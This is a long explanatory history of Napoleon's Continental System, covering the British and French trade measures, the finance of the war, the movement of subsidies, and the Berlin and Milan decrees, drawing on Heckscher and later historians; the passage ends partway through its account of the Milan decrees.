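# The Continental System: Napoleon's failed attempt to defeat Britain by closing Europe to its trade

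## Why Napoleon turned from invasion to trade

The Continental System, also called the Continental Blockade, was Napoleon's ban, from 1806 to 1814, on trade between Britain and the parts of Europe that he ruled or could pressure. He announced it in Berlin on 21 November 1806, five weeks after his army had destroyed Prussia's. He wanted to force the British government to make peace by depriving British merchants and manufacturers of their European customers. The ban failed, and Britain was still at war with him when he abdicated in April 1814. By then, his efforts to enforce it had helped to draw his armies into Portugal, Spain and Russia.

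### A land power and a sea power

By November 1806 Britain and France had been at war for almost fourteen years, apart from the Peace of Amiens, which lasted from March 1802 to May 1803. Revolutionary France had declared war on Austria and Prussia in 1792 and on Great Britain on 1 February 1793. Austria, Russia, Prussia and various smaller states joined Britain in one coalition after another, lost, made terms, and in some cases joined again. Much of Britain's contribution to the fighting on land was money. Heckscher's *The Continental System* (1918), still the starting point for work on the subject, puts the official subsidies to allies at about £14.3 million by 1802.

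France usually won on land. It had close to thirty million people, almost twice the population of the United Kingdom, and from 1793 its governments conscripted men into very large armies. Napoleon, a general who seized power in late 1799 and became emperor in 1804, used those armies better than any of his opponents used theirs. In late 1805 he beat the Austrians at Ulm and then the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. On 14 October 1806 his troops broke the Prussian army in two battles, at Jena and Auerstedt.

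At sea, by contrast, Britain was stronger, in good part because of how it taxed and borrowed. O'Brien (2011), in *The Contributions of Warfare with Revolutionary and Napoleonic France*, traces British naval strength to the 1650s, when the republican government that followed the Civil War enlarged the standing navy and began to tax domestic production. Later governments borrowed against those taxes and spent much of the money on ships. Taxes rose from 6.7 per cent of national income in the wars of the 1690s to 18.2 per cent by 1812–15. France, with land frontiers to fight over, never spent on that scale at sea. By 1799 the Directory, the five-man executive that Napoleon overthrew, admitted that not one vessel still sailed under the French flag.

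Napoleon first planned to defeat Britain by invading it. From 1803 he gathered an army in camps around Boulogne, with a flotilla of small craft to carry it across the Channel. The craft could not survive an encounter with British warships, so the plan depended on the French fleet, later joined by the Spanish, controlling the Channel long enough for the troops to cross. The fleets never gained that control. In August 1805, with Austria and Russia arming against him, Napoleon abandoned the invasion and marched the army to southern Germany.

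Two months later, on 21 October 1805, the British navy destroyed the main Franco-Spanish fleet at the battle of Trafalgar, off the coast of Spain. Napoleon had already cancelled that year's invasion, but the defeat removed any realistic prospect of another attempt, and with it his only direct way of reaching Britain. The historian Geoffrey Ellis, in the encyclopedia entry *Continental System* (2018), describes the System as a "last resort", improvised by a landlocked power whose navy could not leave harbour.

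Napoleon's turn from invasion to trade was more gradual than it can appear, because he was already waging a trade war while his army waited at Boulogne to invade Britain. In June 1803 he ordered the confiscation of all goods coming from Britain or its colonies, and in March 1804 he closed French ports to any ship that had sailed from a British port. After Trafalgar, the trade war was the means he had left to fight Britain.

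### What Britain sold, and to whom

Britain in 1806 was the world's leading industrial country, and cotton was its most conspicuous success. According to figures that Heckscher reproduces, it exported cotton cloth and other cotton manufactures worth £9.75 million that year, half as much again as in 1803, and yarn worth £0.74 million. Customs clerks calculated these "official values" at fixed prices, so the growth was in quantity. When Napoleon banned foreign cotton cloth in February 1806, his government said publicly that it would have banned yarn too if it had thought French mills could spin the finer grades.

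The other great branch of British commerce was the trade in colonial goods, which were sugar, coffee, cotton, tobacco, spices and other produce from outside Europe. British merchants brought these goods to London and Liverpool and shipped a large part of them on to European buyers. Re-exports, or goods imported and then sold abroad, rose from 21 per cent of all British exports in 1792 to just over 36 per cent in 1800.

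The war had helped British trade by ruining its competitors. Before the Revolution, France re-exported West Indian produce worth more than its exports of textiles, wines and spirits combined. In 1791 the slaves of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), France's richest sugar colony, rose against their masters. In *Wars, Blockade, and Economic Change in Europe, 1792–1815*, Crouzet (1964) blames that revolt more than anything else for the early collapse of French colonial trade.

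Estimates of how much Britain sold to the Continent vary with the year and with what they count. World History Encyclopedia's *Continental System* gives 40 per cent of total exports, in its account of an earlier embargo in 1800. The biographer Andrew Roberts, quoted in the blog post *International trade simply wasn't the zero-sum game that Napoleon assumed* (Isegoria, 2025), says that when Napoleon acted the Continent took a third of Britain's direct exports and three-quarters of its re-exports. The two accounts are roughly consistent. If re-exports made up 36 per cent of the total, as in 1800, Roberts's figures imply that the Continent took a little under half of everything Britain sold abroad. A smaller re-export share would bring the result closer to 40 per cent.

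Continental Europe bought a large share of Britain's exports, including most of the colonial goods that Britain re-exported. But half or more of British exports went to places beyond the reach of French soldiers and customs officers, especially across the Atlantic.

France had come to depend on the ships of neutrals, states that took neither side in the war. The most important neutral was the United States. American ships carried the produce of French and Spanish colonies to Europe by way of American ports, along with a good deal of British West Indian produce. By 1806 this transit trade was worth $60 million a year, one and a half times as much as the United States' exports of its own goods. This trade did not make up for what the French and Spanish ports had lost. Crouzet notes that ships entering and leaving Nantes totalled 54,000 tons in 1806, against 80,000 in the peace year of 1802,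 and that Barcelona's colonial trade by neutral ship was a third of what its direct trade had been in 1804.

### More than a century of trade war

Almost nothing in the policy of 1806 was new. It grew out of mercantilism, the doctrine that a country grows rich by exporting more than it imports and gathering gold and silver. Heckscher points out that the doctrine assumed the world contains a fixed amount of trade, shipping and bullion, so that one country can gain only what another loses. He finds this assumption in the writings of Louis XIV's minister Colbert. On that view, a tariff and a blockade do much the same job. A government kept out its rival's goods in peacetime to get rich, and did so more harshly in wartime to win.

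In 1678 England banned French wine, brandy, silk, linen, paper and many other goods. The law called the trade "a common nuisance" and ordered officials to destroy the goods even when English warships had captured them. France retaliated, and for the next hundred years the two countries usually banned each other's goods. The bans stopped much less trade than the laws suggest. Adam Smith, who served as a customs commissioner in Scotland, believed that smugglers had become the main carriers of goods between the two countries.

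The Eden Treaty of 1786 was one real attempt at peace in trade, and it cut most duties to between 10 and 15 per cent. French textile towns hated it and blamed British competition for the industrial slump of 1788, and opinion across France agreed with them. Heckscher doubts that the damage was as bad as they said, since some French manufacturers reported learning quickly from their rivals. But the complaint persisted after the treaty ended and made a return to import bans popular.

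France returned to banning imports as soon as war broke out. In March 1793 the Convention, France's revolutionary assembly, banned a long list of textiles, metalwork and pottery, and in October it banned all British manufactures. Anyone who imported, sold or bought them faced twenty years in irons, and anyone who wore them became a political suspect. The Directory renewed the ban in 1796 and extended it to goods that had merely passed through British hands. Officials even excluded Genevan watches because the works contained a little steel, presumably British.

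The British government was also attacking French trade, using warships and privateers. O'Rourke (2005), in *The worldwide economic impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, follows Heckscher in arguing that each side mainly wanted to stop the other from exporting, and that neither made a sustained effort to cut off the other's supplies. Britain ordered its captains in June 1793 to stop grain ships bound for France, but dropped the order fourteen months later. Its more consistent aim was to take over the trade of its enemies and, where it could, of neutral countries, and it was willing to sell to France in the process. In 1812 a speaker in Parliament remarked that the French army's clothing came from Yorkshire.

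Bans on British goods had a poor record even before Napoleon adopted them. France and the Netherlands together bought 15 per cent of British exports in 1792 and still bought 12 per cent in 1800, after seven years of war and very strict prohibitions.

The most instructive failure was the Directory's law of January 1798, which let French captors seize any neutral ship and its whole cargo if they found anything British on board, even a blanket on the captain's bunk. Neutral captains stayed away. Within the year their carrying trade along the French coast had fallen by two-thirds and their foreign trade with France by a quarter, while British merchants, who had naval convoys to protect them, gained business. Heckscher calls this method a self-blockade, in which a country without the ships to close its enemy's ports closes its own ports to the enemy's goods. Napoleon repealed the law within weeks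 of taking power, but seven years later he adopted the same method for a whole continent.

### What Jena changed

Partial bans on British goods were easy to evade because traders could bring the goods in through neighbouring territory. Reinhard, a French envoy in Hamburg, wrote in 1798 that if only Hamburg and its sister ports shut the British out, the cargoes would land in Danish territory next door and come in from there. An effective ban needed Denmark and Prussia to help and Russia at least not to interfere. French governments had wanted such a ban for years but lacked the power to impose it. In 1795 they told their envoy at The Hague that the alliance with Holland should close the coast to Britain from Bayonne, near the Spanish border, to the north of Friesland.

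By the autumn of 1806 Napoleon was much closer to controlling Europe's coast. He ruled France, Belgium and northern Italy himself, his brothers Louis and Joseph were kings of Holland and Naples, and Spain was his ally. The large gap was northern Germany, where British goods went up the rivers to the inland fairs. His victory at Jena closed that gap. As he later pointed out, it gave him the Weser, the Elbe, the Trave and the Oder, and the coast as far east as the Vistula. He occupied Berlin before the end of October and issued the Berlin Decree from there. Peace talks with Britain had broken down that summer, and he hoped that the threat to its exports would force the British government to reopen them.

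Portugal, Denmark, Sweden and Russia were still outside the system. This was a serious weakness, and it meant the plan could succeed only if it kept expanding.

Napoleon knew that a self-blockade would hurt his own side. In December 1806 he wrote to Louis that the obstacles to trade with England would "undoubtedly injure Holland and France" but were necessary. He expected Britain to suffer more and give way first, partly because he thought its credit and its subsidies to allies depended on exports.

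The American naval historian Alfred Thayer Mahan, writing in the 1890s, thought the policy perverse because it drove off neutral carriers, which France needed far more than Britain did, and so helped Britain. Heckscher replied that Mahan had misunderstood Napoleon's aim, which was to defeat Britain economically. Napoleon could not do that while neutral ships carried British goods to Europe. Heckscher's argument shows that the policy was consistent with Napoleon's aim, but not that Napoleon was right about how the British economy worked, which Heckscher was careful to treat as a separate question.

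### Chronology, 1806–1814

- 16 May 1806: Britain declares a blockade of the coast from Brest to the Elbe.
- 14 October 1806: Napoleon's armies defeat Prussia at Jena and Auerstedt.
- 21 November 1806: Napoleon issues the Berlin Decree, which founds the Continental System.
- July 1807: Russia and Prussia make peace with Napoleon at Tilsit and agree to join the System.
- November–December 1807: Britain issues new Orders in Council, government decrees that make neutral ships trading with Napoleon's Europe pass through British ports. Napoleon answers with the two Milan Decrees, and the United States forbids its ships to sail for foreign ports.
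- May 1808: Spain rises against the French, and its overseas markets open to British merchants.
- July 1810: Napoleon annexes Holland and sets up a regular system of licences, paid permits for forbidden trade.
- August–October 1810: the Trianon tariff admits colonial goods at very high duties, and the Fontainebleau Decree steps up the war on British manufactures.
- December 1810: Napoleon annexes the German North Sea coast, and Russia breaks with his trade policy.
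- June 1812: Napoleon invades Russia. In the same month Britain withdraws its Orders in Council against American ships, too late to prevent the United States from declaring war.
- April 1814: Napoleon abdicates, and France repeals the decrees.

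## How closing Europe was meant to bankrupt Britain

Napoleon expected the closing of Europe to break Britain's finances, and through them its government's will to fight. Heckscher reconstructs the reasoning from letters, speeches and official pamphlets. Set out as a chain, with the assumption behind each step in brackets, it runs:

1. British merchants lose their European customers, and exports fall. (They have nowhere else to sell.)
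2. Specie, meaning gold and silver coin, stops flowing into Britain and begins to flow out. (Sales to Europe were what brought it in.)
3. The Bank of England runs short of gold, and British credit collapses. (That credit rests on the Bank's gold.)
4. Manufacturers lay off workers, who riot. (The riots threaten the government.)
5. The government can no longer pay its allies' armies. (It can pay them only in gold or through exports to the Continent.)
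6. Alone and short of money, it makes peace.

Half or more of British merchants' exports already went to places Napoleon could not reach, so the assumption that they had nowhere else to sell was wrong from the start. Markets outside both Europe and the United States increased their share of Britain's exports of its own products from 31.7 per cent in 1805 to 59.3 per cent by 1808, as European ports were closing and American ships were confined to harbour. Part of that increase in share reflects sales lost in Europe and America rather than sales gained elsewhere.

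### A theory about gold

Most of these ideas were older than Napoleon's rule. In January 1793 the deputy Kersaint told the Convention that England's credit rested on "fictitious riches", that its wealth lay almost entirely in the Bank, and that only maritime trade supported the Bank. Forecasts of British bankruptcy were common in Britain too. Adam Smith had warned in the 1770s that public debts would probably ruin all the great nations of Europe in the long run, and Britain's debt had almost doubled since then.

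The argument about allies came from the Chevalier de Guer, a royalist who fled to England and studied its finances. He pointed out that a century earlier, British armies had fought in the Netherlands and Westphalia, where merchants could sell British goods and so raise money to pay the troops. By the 1790s France held the Belgian ports, and the fighting had moved to the upper Rhine and the Danube. The British government therefore had to either ship gold, which would endanger every bank that issued notes, or let the exchange rate fall until trade suffered. Napoleon praised de Guer's work in 1803 and had one of his articles printed in the official newspaper.

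Napoleon's own economics were cruder. He thought a country gained when gold came in and lost when gold went out, largely regardless of what it got in exchange. In April 1808 he told his brother Louis how to smuggle Dutch gin to England: "They must pay with money, never with goods, never, do you understand?" In 1811 his finance minister, Gaudin, listed drawing coin out of England among the aims of the French licences. Mollien, who ran the treasury, complained that Napoleon's mistakes in finance were hard to correct because he expressed them in figures, which made them look like mathematics.

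He also despised public debt and paper money, with some reason. The French revolutionary governments had issued notes called assignats, which fell to less than one three-hundredth of their face value. Britain had an enormous debt and a paper currency, so Napoleon concluded that its finances were vulnerable to a similar collapse.

### Taxes, debt and paper money

The British government raised much of the money for the war by taxing its own people. Taxes covered 60 per cent of the war's extra cost, according to Antipa and Chamley (2017) in *Monetary and Fiscal Policy in England during the French Wars (1793-1821)*. Before the war the British paid nearly £18 million a year in tax. Between 1793 and 1815 they paid an average of £12.6 million a year more, after allowing for inflation, according to O'Brien (2007) in *The Triumph and Denouement of the British Fiscal State*. He counts £542.1 million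 in all from the main taxes that the war made necessary. More than half came from higher rates on goods the government already taxed, such as malt, tea, sugar and spirits.

The largest single source was a new tax on income. William Pitt, the prime minister, had expected a short war and borrowed to pay for it. By 1798 he needed far more revenue, but wealthy families hated the idea of telling officials what they earned. He first had officials estimate each household's income from the taxes it already paid on its carriages, servants and windows, and charge up to 10 per cent of that. In 1799 he replaced this with the country's first income tax, which raised £155.6 million by 1815, almost 29 per cent of O'Brien's total. Propertied people accepted it because they feared a French invasion, and Parliament abolished it at the peace of 1802 and again in 1816.

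Napoleon's theory did not account for Britain's tax revenue. A blockade of exports could reduce income tax receipts only by making the British poorer, and it did not affect the taxes they paid on beer and tea. From 1803 to 1813 the government's revenue exceeded its spending, excluding interest, by an average of 2.9 per cent of national income.

Interest was a heavy burden, though, and the government borrowed every year. It mainly sold consols, bonds that paid £3 a year on each £100 of face value and had no repayment date. In the worst months of 1797 buyers paid only about £50 for each £100 of face value, so the government was in effect borrowing at 6 per cent. Borrowing had become so expensive that in that year's second loan, each £100 in cash bought a lender £175 of stock paying 3 per cent, £20 of stock paying 4 per cent, and an annuity of 6s 6d. The Treasury took on £195 of nominal debt,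 and about £6.40 a year in payments, for every £100 it raised.

By the end of the wars the debt had roughly tripled, from £290 million to £860 million, according to Military History Now's *Of Blood and Treasure* (2023). The Cato Institute puts its peak, in 1819, at around 260 per cent of national income. The form of the bonds made a sudden collapse hard to bring about, even though a debt of that size looked likely to end in bankruptcy. An investor who lost faith in a consol could sell it to someone else at a loss, but could not demand his £100 from the Treasury.

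The Bank of England, a private company that acted as the government's banker, promised gold in exchange for its notes. In February 1797, rumours of invasion and then a landing of French troops in Wales led people to demand it. The Bank lost almost £1 million in a week and was left with about £1.3 million in coin and bullion against some £10 million of notes. On 27 February it stopped paying out gold. Parliament confirmed the decision in the Bank Restriction Act, and the suspension lasted until 1821.

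Mollien, then a private citizen, thought that those predicting England's ruin had never had better grounds. The following year he travelled to England alone, with a copy of *The Wealth of Nations*, to see for himself. There was little sign of ruin. Merchants and bankers had publicly agreed to accept the notes, consols had risen on the news, and within about a year the Bank's reserve had recovered to at least £6.5 million.

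Napoleon seems never to have understood how the suspension undermined his plan. A drain of gold can break a bank that must pay gold on demand, but the Bank of England had been free of that obligation since 1797, almost a decade before he issued the Berlin Decree.

O'Brien and Palma (2020) argue in *Danger to the Old Lady of Threadneedle Street* that people kept trusting banknotes they could no longer redeem because of the Bank of England's reputation. For a century it had issued notes cautiously, and it had sometimes refused to lend to the government even in wartime. Their earlier article for the World Economic Forum, *Unconventional monetary policy* (2016), stressed that the state's power to tax made its promise to repay the Bank believable. Bordo and White (1991) argue in *A Tale of Two Currencies* that Britain, the financially stronger country, could abandon gold and borrow heavily because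 lenders trusted it. France's record of default left it dependent on taxes, so Napoleon kept to orthodox monetary rules partly because his government had bad credit.

### How a subsidy reached an ally

Adam Smith had already explained why a country at war needed gold less than people supposed. A country fighting abroad ultimately pays for its army's food, clothing and weapons with its own goods. It could do this through bills of exchange, which were written orders to a merchant in another city to pay a certain sum to whoever held the bill. *A tale of two revolutions* (Neal, 2010) describes the usual eighteenth-century procedure. The British Treasury bought bills that London merchants had drawn on their trading partners abroad, and sent them to the army's quartermaster, who used them to hire troops and buy supplies. Continental merchants readily accepted the bills because they needed a way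 to pay for the goods they imported from Britain.

De Guer thought that closing the Continent to those goods would end the procedure. He had forgotten that a debt in one country can settle a debt in another. American merchants shipped grain to Portugal and Spain in great quantities during the fighting there, and Heckscher thinks that British payments sometimes travelled by that route. With invented figures, a payment to Portugal could work like this:

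1. A Manchester firm sells £10,000 of cloth to a merchant in New York, who now owes £10,000 in England.
2. The New York merchant ships grain to Lisbon, where a dealer now owes him £10,000.
3. He settles his English debt by sending the Manchester firm a bill ordering the Lisbon dealer to pay £10,000 to its holder.
4. The Treasury buys the bill from the firm with tax money and sends it to the Portuguese government as part of its subsidy.
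5. The Portuguese government collects £10,000 from the dealer, in local money, and pays its soldiers.

The cloth never passed through a port that Napoleon controlled, and no gold left England. Britain only needed to earn more from the world as a whole than it spent on imports. Total exports could fall, provided that imports fell as much. The customs figures for 1805–09 show an average surplus of almost £10 million a year, excluding British shipping's earnings. The government's payments abroad in 1808–10, for its own forces and its allies, came to a little over £32 million, or nearly £11 million a year. Heckscher warns that the trade statistics are too poor for exact proof, but the two annual sums are about the same size.

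Subsidies were also a smaller part of the cost of the war than French complaints about British gold imply. Military History Now gives a total of £65 million, paid to around thirty allies. *Guineas and Gunpowder. British foreign policy in the Napoleonic Wars* (2014), a review of Sherwig's history of the subsidies, gives £66 million and calls it modest beside the cost of the army and navy. Either total is about 4 per cent of the £1.6 billion that Military History Now gives as the cost of the wars.

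From 1807 to 1812, when the Continental System was at its strictest, Britain paid only £14.7 million in cash subsidies. Portugal received nearly £6 million, Spain £3.7 million, and Sicily and Sweden about £1.7 million each. British ships could reach all four, which shows a weakness in the plan to cut off subsidies. The states that obeyed Napoleon and kept British goods out were generally not the ones Britain was paying to fight him, and those that changed sides opened their ports.

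### The pound falls

The pound did fall, however. The Bank's notes had mostly stayed close to their value in gold from 1797 to about 1808. In 1809 the pound averaged 21 per cent below par against Hamburg's currency and 23 per cent below par in Paris. At the low point in 1811, the discounts were around 40 per cent. Gold was meanwhile leaving the country, and Napoleon took this as evidence that his policy was working.

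David Ricardo, a stockbroker not yet widely known as an economist, blamed the Bank. In newspaper articles in 1809, and then in a pamphlet, he argued that neither subsidies nor a bad harvest would normally drain a country of gold, since it was usually cheaper to pay foreigners in goods. Merchants were exporting gold, he said, because the Bank had issued too many notes, which had raised prices in Britain, so that gold now bought more abroad than at home. If the Bank had still been redeeming its notes, the outflow would have reduced the amount of money in Britain until prices fell and the drain stopped. Because it wasn't, new notes replaced the exported gold, and the drain could go on indefinitely. The House of Commons' Bullion Committee took up the question in February 1810 and reported in June, largely in Ricardo's favour, but Parliament left the suspension in place.

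The Bank and its defenders replied that it lent new notes only against sound commercial bills, so it could not have issued too many. They blamed the rise in prices on bad harvests, trade blockades and heavy payments abroad. The economist Thomas Malthus added that a country selling grain to Britain might not want any more muslin or hardware and would insist on money instead.

Much of Napoleon's case depends on who was right. If Ricardo was, the blockade had little to do with the pound's fall, which ministers could have stopped whenever they chose by having the Bank reduce the number of its notes in circulation. If his opponents were, the war and the blockade were driving the pound down, roughly as de Guer had predicted. Heckscher sides with Ricardo, but O'Brien and Palma attribute the high price of gold to Napoleon's rise and victories. They point out that the price returned to normal shortly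 after Waterloo, before anyone had fixed a date for resuming gold payments. Antipa and Chamley also find that the notes lost value as the war went badly in 1809 and 1810 and recovered with the peace.

The later research makes it hard to accept Ricardo's explanation as complete, but it does not support the theory that British credit would collapse. O'Brien and Palma put the pound's depreciation between 1797 and 1815 at 30 per cent, which was trivial compared with the collapse of the assignats. Investors never again demanded as much interest on consols as they had in 1797, nine years before the Berlin Decree.

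Neal gives Napoleon more credit than the others do. He writes of the "success" of the Continental System, which he thinks disrupted Britain's customary way of paying for wars in Europe, as Napoleon intended. Exchange rates fluctuated violently after 1808. This affected Wellington, who commanded the British army in Portugal and Spain and had to raise cash by writing bills on the Treasury in London and selling them locally at a heavy discount. In 1808 the government sent the Peninsula more than twenty shipments of coin and bullion, mostly silver, worth almost £2.7 million in total. The navy helped by bringing specie from Mexico, as *Funding War (2)* (2022) recounts.

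Heckscher blames Wellington's troubles on incompetence in London. His main evidence is the recollection of Nathan Rothschild, a banker who had moved from Frankfurt to England. Rothschild said he bought up Wellington's discounted bills, along with gold from the East India Company, and sold the gold to the British government, which then did not know how to get it to Portugal. He sent it through France. "It was the best business I ever did," he said. French officials who counted every coin leaving England as a gain had little reason to object.

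In 1813 Rothschild reorganised the payments more thoroughly. Allies had previously been allowed to draw bills on London and sell them for what they could get, which flooded the market. During the year Rothschild instead quietly bought £700,000 of bills that were already payable in Holland and Frankfurt, and the exchange rate did not fall. The official in charge thought that £100,000 sent in the old way would have disturbed the rate ten times as much.

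Heckscher's conclusion that the obstacle had been one of technique all along goes further than his evidence. The blockade was falling apart by the summer of 1813, so Rothschild's success does not show that the same purchases would have been as easy in 1810. The events of 1809 support Heckscher's view better. Although the pound was sinking, the government paid out £12.4 million abroad that year, more than in the year before, and only about a tenth of it went in gold and silver. Payments still arrived, though they had become expensive and irregular, as Neal maintains.

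Neal's work suggests another reason why they could. O'Rourke, citing it, notes that Napoleon assumed Britain needed a trade surplus to pay for war on the Continent. A country can also use capital from abroad. When foreigners move their savings to London, they hand over claims on their own countries in exchange, and the Treasury can use those claims as readily as the proceeds of exported cloth. Heckscher considered foreign borrowing unthinkable in Britain's position, so his explanation conflicts with Neal's on that point. O'Brien's emphasis on taxes and reputation is compatible with both.

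Napoleon had lived through a revolution in which hungry crowds helped to bring down one regime after another, and he expected the same to happen in London. He told his minister Chaptal that he would have "less fear of a battle against 200,000 men" than of riots over bread. He came closest to success with unemployment, which rose sharply in Britain in the crisis of 1810 to 1812. Riots did break out, but the rioters mostly attacked machinery and left the government alone.

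### Selling grain to the enemy

Although Napoleon feared what hungry crowds could do, he let his subjects sell grain to Britain when British harvests were poor in 1809 and 1810 and France had grain to spare. About 90,000 tons of wheat crossed from France, Holland and Flanders in 1809. In 1810 Britain imported a record 353,500 tons, about a third of it from Napoleon's empire. The British and French governments both issued licences for the trade.

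Many people in Britain thought Napoleon was gaining more from the grain trade than they were. Joseph Marryat, a member of Parliament, complained in February 1810 that French farmers had been too poor to pay their taxes until British buyers raised the price of their grain by half, and that Napoleon's treasury was collecting 18 shillings on every quarter (about 225 kilograms). He wanted the purchases stopped. Neither Marryat nor Napoleon seems to have thought that food was worth more to the hungry country than to the one selling it.

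Historians disagree about why Napoleon sold grain to Britain. J. Holland Rose argued that he meant to ruin Britain by making it pay in gold, and O'Rourke's account is similar. Heckscher found no such plan in the letters Rose cited, in which Napoleon wrote about helping French farmers, bringing in foreign money and raising revenue. Napoleon also charged so much for exports from Danzig, 60 francs a ton, that merchants expected the duty to end the trade, which doesn't fit a plan to drain Britain's gold by selling it wheat. He also stopped exports whenever he feared a shortage at home.

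The documents better support Heckscher's view. Still, the two motives are hard to separate, because Napoleon believed that gold coming into France strengthened it and gold leaving England weakened it. He could have thought the wheat sales would do Britain some harm even if he had no separate plan to ruin it with them.

### Could Napoleon have starved Britain?

Britain had stopped growing all the food it needed some decades before, but it imported little. Nobody recorded the size of the harvest, so Heckscher works from estimates of wheat consumption. On those estimates, net imports supplied between 5 and 6.5 per cent of consumption in an average year between 1801 and 1810, and between 12 and 16 per cent in 1810. These figures overstate Britain's dependence on foreign wheat because they include wheat from Ireland. A third of the 1810 imports came from Napoleon's empire, which was perhaps 4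 or 5 per cent of the wheat the British ate that year.

The rest came largely from the Baltic. In 1800, a year of heavy imports, three Prussian ports supplied 47 per cent of the foreign wheat, and Danzig alone 34 per cent. By 1810 Napoleon had a garrison in Danzig and strong influence over Prussia, so he could make a serious attempt to cut off supplies. In July 1810 his interior minister, Montalivet, suggested that the northern states should all close their ports to Britain if it faced famine.

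In June 1811 Napoleon considered stopping grain exports to Britain but decided against it. He thought the British would buy from America instead, and that he could not prevent Prussia and Poland from exporting, however closely he watched them. He also preferred to route the grain through the German ports he had just annexed and tax it. Heckscher finds it odd that Napoleon accepted he could not stop people on a long coast from selling grain, yet insisted he could stop them from buying cotton and sugar.

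The following year, 1812, came close to being a test. The harvest had failed across Europe and Napoleon was buying grain for his march into Russia, so Britain imported only 55,000 tons of wheat, about half the average for those years. Prices reached a record, and serious food riots broke out, but the government survived and the war effort continued. Heckscher concludes that an attack on food supplies would have hurt Britain more than the attack on exports did, but that even a complete one would probably not have forced it to make peace. O'Rourke leaves the question open.

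One hungry year is a weak test, and two in a row might have gone differently. If no foreign wheat had arrived in 1810, the shortfall would have been considerably larger than in 1812. The government could still have banned distilling from grain, as it had in earlier shortages, or tried rationing for the first time. But in 1800 it could not even make people eat brown bread, and Parliament almost immediately had to repeal the law requiring it.

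Britain imposed the only serious food blockade of these wars. In 1812 and 1813 its navy cut off grain shipments to Norway, which belonged to the Danish crown and imported about a quarter of its food. Norway came closer to starvation than any other country in the period, although small boats continued to evade the blockade with grain from Denmark. The Danish king gave up Norway in January 1814 and cited its people's suffering as one of his reasons.

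## What the decrees ordered and how Britain replied

For most of the war, the British government wanted Napoleon's Europe to keep trading, as long as the goods passed through British ports. Its blockade of Norway, which led to hunger there, was an exception. Napoleon wanted Europe to stop buying from Britain. Both governments nevertheless called their measures blockades and claimed to be retaliating for something the other had done first.

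### The blockade of May 1806 and the Berlin Decree

By long custom, a warship could capture a merchant ship that tried to enter a blockaded port. A court then decided whether the ship and cargo were "lawful prize", meaning the captor could keep them. On 16 May 1806 the British foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, declared a blockade of the whole coast from Brest to the Elbe. The blockade was strict only between the mouth of the Seine and Ostend. Elsewhere, neutral ships could still enter ports if they carried no military supplies or enemy-owned goods and had not loaded at an enemy port.

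Heckscher could not find out how the navy applied these rules, but they seem to have done little harm to neutral trade. American re-exports of colonial goods were higher in 1806 than in 1805 or 1807.

Napoleon used British blockades as his justification for the Berlin Decree of 21 November. Its preamble complained that Britain blockaded places where it did not have a single warship, and that it seized the property of private merchants. The decree then did four things:

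- It declared the British Isles blockaded and banned all trade and correspondence with them.
- It made every British subject in territory occupied by the French a prisoner of war, and his property lawful prize.
- It banned trade in British goods and made anything from Britain's factories or colonies lawful prize. Half the proceeds would compensate merchants who had lost ships to the British.
- It closed the ports to any ship that came directly from Britain or its colonies, or that had called there since the decree.

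The decree applied in France and wherever French troops had control, and it required the foreign minister to send copies to Spain, Naples, Holland and Etruria (Tuscany). Napoleon promised to keep it in force until Britain agreed to leave private property alone at sea, as he said armies did on land.

The blockade of the British Isles was for show, since France had no fleet to enforce it. The lawyer Lord Erskine told the House of Lords that Napoleon might as well have blockaded the moon. The ban on goods was serious, but it left unclear whether French privateers could capture a neutral ship on the open sea for trading with Britain. Napoleon's navy minister, Decrès, told the American envoy that they could not. For the first seven months of 1807 they made no such captures, and insurance premiums fell to 4 per cent. In September, however, Napoleon ruled that British goods on neutral ships were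 liable to confiscation, and the French soon confiscated the British goods aboard the *Horizon*, an American ship that had run aground.

### Britain's Orders in Council

Britain first replied on 7 January 1807 with a mild Order in Council, a measure ministers could issue in the king's name without asking Parliament. The text, which Heckscher prints in an appendix, forbade any vessel to trade between two ports if France or its allies held both, or controlled them enough to keep British ships from trading there. Naval captains had to warn a neutral ship first, but could seize it and its cargo if it carried on. The Order mainly hurt Danish shippers, who had a flourishing trade between Mediterranean ports.

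A less famous instruction of 18 February shows British aims more clearly. In it, Britain told captains to let the ships of Hamburg and Bremen pass "free and unmolested" if they were trading with the United Kingdom, although French soldiers occupied both cities.

Spencer Perceval, then in opposition, thought the January Order was a wasted opportunity. He proposed that all goods bound for France should first have to stop at a British port and be charged a fee there, so that these goods would cost more than Britain's own. In March he became chancellor of the exchequer. British sugar planters in the West Indies were pressing for the same policy. That summer a parliamentary committee blamed American ships carrying sugar from enemy colonies to Europe for pushing the price below the cost of growing it on all but the largest British estates.

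The government issued three new Orders on 11 November 1807 and added more until there were twenty-four. They were so confusing that Lord Grenville, the previous prime minister, doubted whether their drafters had understood them. The main Order began by copying the Berlin Decree. It covered all ports of France and its allies, all other European ports that excluded British ships, and all enemy colonies. Captains were to treat these places "as if the same were actually blockaded", and any ship trading with them or carrying their products was lawful prize.

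The exceptions that followed allowed much of the trade the Order had just banned. A neutral ship could still sail directly:

- between its own country and an enemy colony;
- from Britain, Gibraltar, Malta or an allied port to an enemy port;
- from an enemy port in Europe to a British port in Europe.

An American could therefore still fetch sugar from Martinique, a French colony, and take it home, but he could no longer carry it from there to France or Holland without stopping at a British port. He had to unload it at that port and, if he wanted to send it on, pay a duty of 10 shillings a hundredweight (about 51 kilograms) on brown sugar, 14 on white sugar or 28 on coffee. Heckscher puts these rates at 20 to 30 per cent of the goods' value, or more. American grain and flour were exempt because they did not compete with anything Britain had to sell. Parliament had to add a clause allowing owners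 to destroy their goods in port without paying the duty.

Lord Bathurst, the minister for trade, later summed up the policy by saying that when Napoleon resolved to end all trade with England, England replied that "France should then have no trade but with England."

The government did ban two exports, raw cotton and cinchona bark, which doctors used against fevers. The price of the bark on the Continent rose sevenfold, and Perceval told the Commons that Napoleon's armies were short of medicine. But he also said that the ban was meant to get other British goods into Europe, and that once Napoleon admitted them, bark would be easy to obtain in any quantity. Many of the Orders' critics in Parliament took the talk of blockade literally. They argued that Britain could not starve the Continent and would only encourage it to develop substitutes. Heckscher points out that this was a good argument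 against Napoleon's policy but misunderstood the purpose of Britain's.

### The Milan decrees

Napoleon issued his first Milan decree on 23 November 1807, while he was in Italy, to tighten the existing rules. It explained how officials were to establish that a ship had called at a British port. Such a ship would now be confiscated with its whole cargo, whereas the Berlin Decree had only turned it away. The decree also set rules for certificates of origin, which stated that a cargo was not British.

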